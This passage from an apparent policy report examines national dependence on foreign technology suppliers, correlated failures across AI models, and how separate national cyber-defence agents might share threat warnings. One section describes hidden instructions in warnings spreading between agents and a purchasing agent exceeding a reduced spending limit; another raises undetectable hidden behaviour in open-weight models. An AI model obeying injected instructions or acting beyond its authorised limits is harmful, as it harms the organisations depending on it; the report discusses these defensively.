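Britain chose to leave the EU, so this was not a case of a supplier abandoning a customer. But it matters for any plan to train a model jointly with other countries, because a state can help pay for a shared system for years and then find that its rights depended on membership. The partners could avoid this by agreeing at the start that a country keeps a copy of the model if it leaves, which would be much easier than dividing up a group of satellites. Leaving also need not end all cooperation. The University of Leicester's *UK-EU space cooperation for European strategic autonomy* cites Norway as an example of how a country outside the EU can get the secure signal by paying its share and accepting the security rules.

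### Britain's own satellites: a national programme fails

Britain responded to losing Galileo by planning a replacement. In August 2018 the government announced an 18-month study of a national satellite navigation system, and Prime Minister Theresa May committed £92 million to the study. Tyson (2020), in *UK government reboots independent GPS plans*, cites a Daily Telegraph report that the full system would have cost about £5 billion.

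The UK's satellite navigation programme closed on 30 September 2020 without launching a satellite. It had cost £64 million, according to official figures cited in the blog post *Beam me up, Scotty!* (2020). The government said the work had built useful expertise and that it would look at newer and cheaper designs. Its press release announcing the change, *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK*, describes the country as still "entirely dependent on foreign systems" for navigation.

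Britain got something for the £64 million it spent on the study, which found that a £5 billion system would be poor value. But Britain had a real need, a strong space industry and a clear grievance, and it still could not justify the cost of copying a service that others provided free. It still has that need. The UK government cites an estimate that a long loss of satellite navigation would cost the economy £1 billion a day.

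### Crypto AG: the supplier has a hidden owner

Unlike the suppliers of Skybolt, the F-35 and Galileo, Crypto AG hid who owned it. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to governments, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. The two agencies rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages.

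More than 120 countries bought from Crypto AG, including Iran, India, Pakistan and NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. The Germans sold their share in 1993, but the CIA continued the operation until 2018. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company's Western connections.

Some customers became suspicious. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina thought its enemies had been reading its messages. The company sent an expert to Buenos Aires, who said the main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept using them. A customer with better cryptographers might have found the weakness itself.

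American AI companies are openly American, so a government that sends them its private code knows whose law applies. Crypto AG is a stronger warning against choosing a vendor just because it comes from a neutral or friendly country than against using these companies. It is also a warning about open-weight models, because cryptographers can examine a cipher's design for deliberate weaknesses, but nobody can yet inspect billions of parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. A state with its own copy of a model is therefore much better protected against being cut off than against sabotage.

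### Ukraine in 2022: reliance at its best

Ukraine's experience after Russia's full-scale invasion is the strongest evidence for relying on allied companies. Ukrainian law had required the government to keep much of its data on servers inside the country, but parliament changed this on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices and, by its own account, helped to move about 10 petabytes of data abroad from ministries, universities and companies. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its systems to Amazon's cloud in under 45 days. Russian missiles hit a government data centre early in the war, so keeping all the data in Ukraine could have been disastrous.

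Microsoft spotted new data-destroying software on Ukrainian networks just before the invasion, warned the government and updated its antivirus product within hours. By late 2022, the company valued its free technology and support for Ukraine at more than $400 million. No Ukrainian agency could have watched as many computers around the world or sent out a defence as quickly.

This help worked unusually well for two reasons. Ukraine had experienced staff who knew how to use it, because the country had been defending itself against Russian hackers since at least 2015, when they cut off power to about 230,000 people. The companies, the US government and Ukraine also wanted the same thing. Another middle power could not count on free help in a dispute where American companies had customers on both sides.

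Even in 2022, help from allied suppliers had limits. Ukraine relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, for military communications. Ukrainian sea drones approaching Russian ships in Crimea that year lost their connection and washed ashore because Musk had decided not to activate Starlink there. Gupta points out that Ukraine had no standing to make him activate it.

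### Ukraine in March 2025: the supplier applies pressure

On 28 February 2025 Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued in front of reporters at the White House. Within a week the United States had paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. The United States had also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that supplied commercial satellite images, many of them from the American company Maxar. It restored the aid and intelligence on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

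The pause was deliberate pressure on a partner. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, compared it to hitting a mule across the nose with a piece of wood to get its attention. There is no comparable evidence that the June 2026 export control was meant as pressure, but a government deciding how far to rely on American models should consider both episodes.

It is hard to say how much damage the pause did, because Russia's rapid advance in the Kursk region that week was part of an offensive that had begun earlier. Ukraine also had other sources, so it did not lose all its outside intelligence at once, although they could not replace American warnings of missile launches. France went on sharing intelligence, and a Ukrainian charity had bought access to a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE in 2022.

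Washington may not need a formal order to restrict what a supplier provides. In 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Customers who had no part in the war also lost access, though Gupta reports that the company would still release images case by case, for example for urgent needs.

### The International Criminal Court: what Microsoft did

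In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many people in Europe took this as proof that an American company had cut off the court.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that, saying the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court as a whole. Microsoft accepted that Khan had lost access to its services and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to this. Its statement did not make clear whether Microsoft or the court had disabled the account. The loss of email was therefore limited to one sanctioned official.

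The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), from an Australian defence think tank, goes further, describing "technology sanctions that halted elements" of the court's operations. The sanctions did disrupt the court, but through banks, travel and the legal risk to anyone who helped Khan, as well as through technology. As a precaution, the court still confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. It had time for an orderly switch because Microsoft was still serving it.

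### What predicted a good result

| Case | What the buyer had | What it lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Skybolt | Political leverage, warhead and submarine builders, bombers to fill the gap | A missile of its own | A better missile, and lasting dependence |
| Britain and the F-35 | Voting rights, a large share of the manufacturing | Source code, spare parts, enough engineers | An excellent aircraft that is often unavailable |
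| Israel and the F-35 | Political support, engineers, the right to add software | Full independence from the manufacturer | More freedom than other buyers |
| Britain and Galileo | A strong space industry | Rights that survived leaving the EU | Loss of the secure signal |
| Crypto AG's customers | Working machines | The ability to check them | Decades of exposed messages |
| Ukraine in 2022 | Skilled staff, willing suppliers | Control over the services | Government data and services survived |
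| Ukraine in March 2025 | Skilled staff, a few other sources | Leverage, a full replacement | About a week without American intelligence |
| International Criminal Court | Time to change software | Leverage over Washington | One official lost email; the court is switching |

Skilled staff made the most consistent difference. They let Britain use Polaris, Israel modify its aircraft and Ukraine move its data in weeks, and a shortage of them kept British F-35s on the ground. A middle power can pay for skilled staff whether it builds its own agents or relies on allied vendors. But staff could not restore Ukraine's access to allied intelligence when it was cut off in 2025.

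Bargaining power mattered most when the supplier had something to lose. Kennedy wanted Macmillan's government to survive, whereas Trump was willing to let Ukraine suffer. Britain's large stake in the F-35 brought it contracts and votes but not the source code, so being a large customer does not guarantee control. Israel had both access to code and people who could use it, and access is of little use without such people.

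Eight cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since Israel had nearly all of them at once. The selection also makes dependence look more dangerous than it usually is, because cut-offs get more coverage than uneventful reliance. American allies, for example, have used GPS for decades with little trouble.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Access to a hosted AI model can fail all at once, as it did when Anthropic switched off its two best models within hours of receiving a letter. The Strategist argues that the same is true of other foreign systems, including advanced weapons, but an aircraft would decline more gradually. After the pause in aid to Ukraine, some European politicians worried that the F-35 had a "kill switch", which the American-led programme office denied. Even without one, withholding spare parts and software updates would make the aircraft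 less useful, but this would take weeks or months and leave its owner some time to negotiate.

Britain still had working bombers when it bargained for Polaris. A government whose only defensive agent has just stopped working would have to bargain without its protection, so it needs to agree terms and set up a fallback beforehand.

AI models also go out of date much faster than fighter jets. Britain plans to fly its F-35s until 2069. At the 4.7-month doubling rate, a downloaded model that was never replaced would be behind by a factor of about 34 after two years. A copy therefore protects a country well in a short dispute, but poorly if the dispute lasts.

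On the other hand, replacing a model is far easier than replacing a missile. Britain waited more than five years for its first Polaris patrol, while Mozilla found it trivial to change the model inside a finished harness. A state with a tested harness and an open-weight model on its own computers could replace a lost vendor model the same day, though the resulting agent would be weaker.

Satellite navigation is probably the closest comparison, since it is also a remote service that a foreign government can withdraw without warning. Phones cope with the loss of one system by using several at once, as they did when Galileo failed in 2019. A harness that can use several models would give a defensive agent similar protection. Europe had to spend more than $11 billion to build an independent system, but navigation satellites stay useful for over a decade, whereas a national AI model would need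 replacing within months.

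## What happens when many countries share one platform

When Galileo failed in 2019, GPS still worked because the fault was in ground equipment that only Galileo used. Similarly, ten countries' separate defensive agents would avoid failing together only if they made different mistakes. Separate agents would also probably cost more and catch fewer attacks than one shared agent.

### How separate systems fail at once

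*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, mentions an aircraft that crashed even though it had three copies of a critical system, because one vibration affected all three. If each copy failed independently on one flight in 1,000, all three would fail together on one flight in a billion. That calculation does not hold when a common-cause failure like this one is possible.

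Countries that rent the same hosted agent share its updates, login keys and data centres. Those that each download the same open-weight model avoid this but still share the model's blind spots. Hosting a product at home doesn't remove its flaws. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, says that in 2021 hackers linked to China exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, including copies that federal agencies ran on their own premises.

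### Two attacks and an error

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that organisations used to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019 and used Orion's updates to get into customers' systems. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. Nine American federal agencies were among the victims.

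The second number is small because the attackers wanted only a few valuable targets. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* says their main purpose was espionage. Attackers who wanted to destroy data could have used the same update against many more customers.

In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a group linked to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that let people into their email. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in 2021. A second flaw let the forged passes open company and government accounts too. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, found that the group could enter essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world. The group read the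 mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, partly because other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update to Falcon, the security software it sells to run on customers' computers, and the update crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed, and many were stuck restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million machines. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers that hospitals and airlines depended on.

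Recovery took about ten days. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. An organisation with a mix of systems was therefore partly protected.

Customers had installed both Orion and Falcon to look after their own networks. Such tools need wide access, and a blue agent that repairs live systems would need even more. If ten countries ran the same agent and accepted the same bad update, the update could take down hospitals in all ten without any attacker.

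### The argument over monoculture

Security specialists had worried about shared software long before these incidents. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, called Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing a danger to national security. They compared it to farming, where one disease can destroy a harvest if every field contains the same crop. *The Cost of Principle* (2003) quotes their fear that critical infrastructure could be "disrupted in a single blow" and their proposal to "break the monoculture". They wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. The digital rights group EDRi reports that the security company @stake dismissed Daniel Geer over the report, saying it had not approved the release.

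Critics replied that attackers go after whatever is popular. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes the analyst Gartenberg, who pointed out that Apple's computers had plenty of viruses in the early 1990s, when their market share was larger. Gartenberg argued that attackers would turn to other systems too if those systems grew. This is probably right about the number of attacks. But Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about how much damage one attack could do, and splitting the market limits that. The critics' argument also doesn't apply to a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, which involved no attacker.

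A vendor can also add some diversity to its own product. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would randomly rearrange its code, so an attack that worked on one computer would be less likely to work on the next. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, Geer felt "total vindication" but thought the underlying risk was unchanged. An AI vendor would find it harder to add this kind of diversity, because many of a model's blind spots come from training and can't be reshuffled each time it starts.

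*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warned against condemning shared algorithms solely because of the comparison with farming. It deals with decisions such as hiring and lending, where usually no enemy is looking for a shared weakness, so its argument is weaker for cyber defence. But it is right that the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a shared agent may be good enough to make up for the risk of everyone failing together.

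### Ten countries, with invented figures

A calculation with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Ten countries face the same attack. They can share one agent that misses the attack 5% of the time, or each can build its own that misses it 10% of the time. The national agents may sometimes miss the attack together because they use the same base model.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Average number of countries breached | Chance that all ten fall | Chance that at least one falls |
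|---|---|---|---|
| One shared agent, misses 5% | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Ten national agents, miss 10%, 60% of misses shared | 1 | About 6% | About 39% |
| Ten national agents, miss 10%, 10% of misses shared | 1 | About 1% | About 62% |
| Ten national agents, miss 10%, fully independent | 1 | One in ten billion | About 65% |

If 60% of each agent's misses come from the shared base model, that model causes all ten countries to miss the same attack 6% of the time (0.6 × 10%). The agents also miss attacks for unrelated reasons, but all ten will almost never do so at once. With these figures, building separately makes a collective failure less likely only if the agents share fewer than half of their misses.

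Building separately doubles the average number of breaches in every case. It also makes a breach in at least one country much more likely, which is bad for allies that hold each other's secrets, because a spy may need to get into only one of them.

Whether countries should switch from a shared agent to national ones depends on how much worse it is for ten countries to be breached together than one at a time. Switching to national agents that share 10% of their misses adds half a breach on average and cuts the chance of all ten being breached together by four percentage points. To justify the switch, the extra harm from a joint breach, beyond that of the ten breaches themselves, would have to equal about 12.5 single breaches (0.5 ÷ 0.04). That is possible, since the countries would have no unaffected ally to help them recover, but it is a large assumption.

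The case for separate national agents is much easier to make if they are as good as the shared one. If each agent misses 5% of attacks and 10% of those misses are common to all ten, an attack still breaches 0.5 countries on average, but the chance of losing all ten falls to about 0.5%. Diversity therefore helps if the agents really differ and are as good as the shared one.

### Programs written separately

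In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing the answer by a vote among the versions. The method works best if the versions fail independently, which people had mostly assumed without checking. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately do fail independently.

For the experiment, published in 1986, students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on another million. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right about 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two tests, eight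 versions failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. For example, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved students at both universities, so a common teacher did not explain them. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone.

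Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small program and concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs drew the wrong circle around three points, including programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages.

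Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average group of three failed 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 tests. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Correlated errors in AI models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, but the more accurate models also tended to share errors across companies. The 60% here measures how often two models agree when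 both are wrong, so it is a different quantity from the invented 60% in the ten-country example.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that is legitimate agreement about unsuitable applicants, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions can be far from independent.

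Later work supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their behaviour not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. More capable models were more alike in this part of their behaviour, while sharing a supplier made no clear difference. Seven models are too few to rule out the modest effect of sharing a supplier that Kim and colleagues found.

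Ross and colleagues also explain why adding more agents stops helping. If the unexplained part of one agent's behaviour has variance σ², and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving ρσ², which in their experiment was about half the variance of a single model.

Different agents can also fail together when they all receive the same bad information. When Ross and colleagues fed every agent in a simulated market the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times further from true value than in a market of random traders. National agents that all relied on one corrupted list of threats might fail in a similar way.

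Different countries' "national" models may not be fully separate. One cheap way to build a model is distillation, which means training it on the answers of a stronger one. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct attacks they needed to fool a given share of a group of models. After they trained 20 classifiers of handwritten digits on one teacher model's labels, they needed fewer attacks to fool 85% of the group, although each classifier was about as easy to fool as before. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus showed the same pattern. Governments that each tested only their own model would miss this shared weakness.

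### What different models add to cyber defence

The evidence is more encouraging for finding flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of model and agent software each search the same production program twice. The program's flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised them from published reports. Together, the combinations found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found 160 (60%), and 38 of the 265 were found by only one combination.

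Part of that variety is chance, since two runs of the same model also found different flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde could count only what at least one model had found, and other tests on the same code found 65 more defects, of all kinds, that the 48 main runs had missed. Even so, this is the most relevant study for a defensive agent, and it gives a country a good reason to run several models itself. If ten countries each ran a single, different model, they would be less likely to fail together, but each would still miss whatever its own model missed.

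Weaker models add much less on harder jobs. In *ExploitGym* (2026), agents had to turn known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 led, and the other models managed 61 attacks between them, only four of which both leaders had missed. *PatchIsland* (2026) found much the same with repairs. A group of different agents fixed up to 87 flaws, but the two weaker agents fixed only two and one, respectively, that the strongest pair had missed. A national agent a few months behind the frontier may therefore be more useful as a fallback than as a second opinion.

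Adding a different kind of tool may help more than adding another language model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports that models mistook harmless code in a test program for a database weakness in all 25 runs. A conventional scanner, which follows fixed rules, found different problems from the models. Snyk sells such a scanner, so it has an interest in this result, but the British government's trial also used scanners and models together.

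Pairing red and blue agents creates a related problem within a single country. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model writes, defends and tests software, its failures at each stage tend to coincide. If both agents in a Cyber Shield pair ran on the same model, the red agent might never try the attacks that the blue agent cannot detect.

Buyers can at least measure the diversity of models before paying for it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, roughly estimated how similarly 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen to be different gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method needs only a model's outputs, so a government could use it on closed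 models, but nobody has yet shown that it works for agents.

### Whether a large vendor repairs its flaws faster

Supporters of a shared platform can reply that one large vendor will find and fix its flaws faster than ten national agencies. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in just over an hour. After the State Department reported strange activity in its email, Microsoft identified 21 other affected organisations, so one customer's report helped the others.

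Large vendors can also reform. Joyce (2024), a member of the board that criticised Microsoft, reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board* significant efforts by the company to replace old technology and improve its basic security.

The reply is more convincing about repair than about discovery. CrowdStrike's mistake was obvious because computers crashed, but in both attacks a customer noticed the intruder before the vendor did. FireEye, a security company, detected a break-in on its own network in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds, almost two years after the Russians had first entered SolarWinds' network. Microsoft did not notice that somebody was using its key until the State Department called, and nine months later it still did not know how the thieves had got it. A country that relied entirely on its vendor to detect intruders would have been worse off than the State Department, which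 had its own staff looking for them.

### The price of having few suppliers

The State Department detected the intruders partly because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of access to mailboxes. Its staff had written an alert that searched this log for unusual activity. Customers on cheaper plans could not see the log. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such records as standard at no extra charge.

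A dominant vendor of defensive agents could likewise charge extra for a record of what its agent did on a ministry's network. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that relying on a few cloud and model providers creates a single point of failure and weakens customers' bargaining position. For now, competition between models is strong. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, Anthropic's Opus 5 cost about $1.34 per confirmed flaw, while the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash cost about $0.05. A government is more likely to be locked in by the harness, logs and staff training around the model, which would be expensive to replace even if a cheaper model were available.

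## How separate national agents can work together

Countries that run different defensive agents are less exposed to one vendor's mistakes, but their agents can help each other only by passing on what they find. In a federated design, each owner runs its own agent and the agents exchange findings under shared rules. Britain's Cyber Shield would work this way among organisations inside one country. A federated design is harder between countries because no government can give orders to both sides.

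*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for the Australian government, compares federation to civil aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems, but is routine because both countries follow common international rules. Only parts of such a framework exist for national agents.

Suppose an agent at a Canadian power company catches an intruder who got in through a flaw in remote-access software, and a Japanese power company uses the same software. Canada has to describe the attack and decide what Japan may see. Japan then has to check the warning, and somebody there has to authorise the repair.

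### Describing the attack

The usual format for sharing threat information is STIX, which lists malicious files, internet addresses, attack techniques and similar items in a form software can read. It also records links between them, such as which file belongs to which malware. A protocol called TAXII carries this data between organisations. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the pair one of the most mature and widely adopted approaches, but *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) describes their adoption as fragmented. It cites an analysis of about 6 million STIX objects in which security providers produced only 2,063 unique objects a day.

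A valid STIX file can still be wrong. OASIS, which maintains the standard, treats data quality and interoperability as outside the specification. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) gave three models the findings from several intrusions and asked for STIX files. Every file was valid and included all the techniques and indicators supplied, but the models also invented links. The open-weight GLM 5.2 wrote 73 links where only 38 were correct.

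The models did worse with raw evidence, finding only a quarter to a third of the indicators that analysts had labelled. An agent that wrote its own warnings might therefore leave out most of the attacker's traces. Each model in this test got a whole report and a single instruction, so an agent that worked through the evidence in stages might do better.

Even a correct file can mislead if the two countries read it differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order for a quantity of 18 on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent uses this to order 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Similarly, "contained" in a threat report could mean that the intruder has gone or only that somebody has unplugged one computer.

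### Deciding who may see it

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than differing report formats. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, and 17 named exposing sensitive information as a recurring problem, while seven named translating reports into different formats.

Many national cyber teams share reports through MISP, an open-source platform on which the sender chooses how widely each report may be shared. Senders also label reports using the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colours run from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The STIX format lets senders apply different colours to different parts of a report, so Canada could share the attacker's address widely while restricting the victim's name. But the recipient's software has to follow those labels. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Data Markings* explains that the company's platform ignores labels on individual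 parts of a report when it imports one, so it could pass on the victim's name with everything else.

If the Canadian finding is classified, national release rules apply as well. NATO's standardisation agreements include a common format for confidentiality labels and a way to attach them to data. Members choose whether to adopt each agreement. Japan is not a NATO member, so Canada would have to rely on a separate agreement with it.

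Classified networks also have guards, systems that check what may pass in or out. John Wunder, who was working on the STIX standard, warned in OASIS's *Object Level Markings* (2016) that few or no guards could pass the standard's file format or understand its fine-grained labels. Guards have probably improved since then, but moving data between systems has remained a problem. According to The Record, the number of threat indicators shared through an automated American government service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one unnamed agency stopped contributing over security concerns about transferring data from its system.

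AI can help remove sensitive details, but somebody has to decide what to remove. In Vasan and colleagues' tests, models told to put privacy first found nearly every planted identifier but also removed useful evidence. When told to keep the report useful, they leaked identifiers. Sending the unedited report to a foreign company would defeat the purpose of redaction, but Canada could run GLM 5.2 on government computers, and it did about as well as the closed models in these tests.

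### Checking that the warning is genuine

The Japanese agent needs to know who sent the warning and whether it is true. Two newer protocols help the agents connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives an agent a standard way to use tools and data, such as a threat database. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. An A2A agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to log in. The card can carry a digital signature, but A2A does not establish whether the Canadian government has authorised the agent to speak for it.

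Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system that links every agent to an organisation that others can verify. Each organisation would also sign the records of what its agents did, which would help investigators reconstruct an incident that crossed a border. But the signature would prove only that the organisation vouched for the record. If an intruder controlled the Canadian agent, its false warnings could carry valid signatures.

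A warning can also contain hidden instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that outside data can carry such instructions into an agent's input. If the Japanese agent obeyed them and passed them on, they could spread from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant instructions over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They recommend that a separate agent with no permission to act rewrite untrusted text before the main agent reads it.

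Even without hidden instructions, a false report can cause harm if recipients block whatever it names. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026), Galloway, Chang and colleagues sent 30 security vendors harmless files that looked suspicious. Each file contacted a unique web address, so the researchers could trace who ran or shared the file. About 67% of the vendors analysed the files, but only 17% shared what they extracted. Once vendors shared an address, defenders almost always blocked it or took it down.

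Those files were harmless, so an attacker might get an innocent organisation's address blocked in a similar way. This would probably be harder than in the experiment, where the researchers owned the addresses and no ordinary users depended on them. Vendors often took hours or days to share their findings, which slows defence but leaves time to notice a forgery. National agents that shared findings and acted on them within seconds would lose that time.

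The Japanese agent runs the same remote-access software, so it could protect itself by testing the reported flaw on a copy. A warning that includes a working test is much easier to verify than a list of addresses, but it also gives anyone who intercepts it a way to attack.

### Authorising the repair

STIX can carry a recommended course of action, but the power company in Japan still decides whether to follow it. Its agent should check that it has permission immediately before making the change. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit, which its owner cuts to $10,000 during a long negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. A defensive agent could similarly make a change during a maintenance window that the company has cancelled.

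The Canadian agent might be able to enter the Japanese network and make the repair itself. Most countries' criminal law forbids unauthorised access to computers, but governments disagree about whether international law forbids another state from entering a network without consent. France has said that this can violate its sovereignty, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a specific rule against it.

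Police have removed software from computers in other countries before. In 2019 French police took over a server that controlled the Retadup malware and used it to make more than 850,000 infected computers, many of them in Latin America, delete the malware. Deleting Retadup removed a program that no owner wanted, but an agent that changed a power company's settings could cut off electricity. If a Japanese agent did this in Canada, Canadian engineers could not reverse the damage without Japanese help, so the two countries would need to agree beforehand on any action that a foreign agent may take.

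### When two agents change the same system

Automated systems can also undo each other's work, as happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three independent programs that updated the internet addresses of a database service. One program checked that its list of addresses was newer than the current one, but was then badly delayed. During the delay, a second program installed an even newer list. The first program then overwrote that list with its older one, which the second program deleted as out of date. The service was left with no addresses, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but related problems lasted into the next afternoon.

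These were conventional programs, and all of them belonged to one company. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents working for separate owners. Each agent received its own request to change the same software, and a trial succeeded only if the combined program satisfied both requests. The researchers compared this with giving both requests to one agent.

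| Task and model | One agent with both requests | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting changes, Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
| Changes that must fit together, Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Conflicting changes, open-weight average | 60% | 19% |
| Changes that must fit together, open-weight average | 72% | 53% |

Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subject, but some read messages too late or agreed on a design and then did something else. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had found similar problems with older models. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both jobs.

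Both studies chose tasks likely to conflict, so real failure rates may be much lower. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) had agents separately redo 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a tool for building websites. Only one of 834 runs produced changes that worked alone but failed together. But human reviewers may already have removed the conflicts from those changes. When the researchers built tasks in which one change broke something the other relied on, 97% of runs failed. An accurate message describing the other agent's finished change rescued 82% of runs, which suggests that agents should report exactly what they have changed.

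*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. It gives each agent a separate part of the code and fixes the order in which their work is combined. A power company could similarly let only its own agent change the network, while foreign agents submit proposals. It should enforce this through the harness's permissions, because instructions alone may not work. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), naming one agent as leader in the prompt did not make teams reliably more successful.

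### What exercises have measured

NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs Locked Shields, the largest exercise of its kind, every year. The 2026 exercise had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* reports that a joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first of 16, so distant countries can defend a network together, even when one is outside NATO. But the exercise ranked teams of people, so the result is weak evidence about whether the countries' agents could cooperate.

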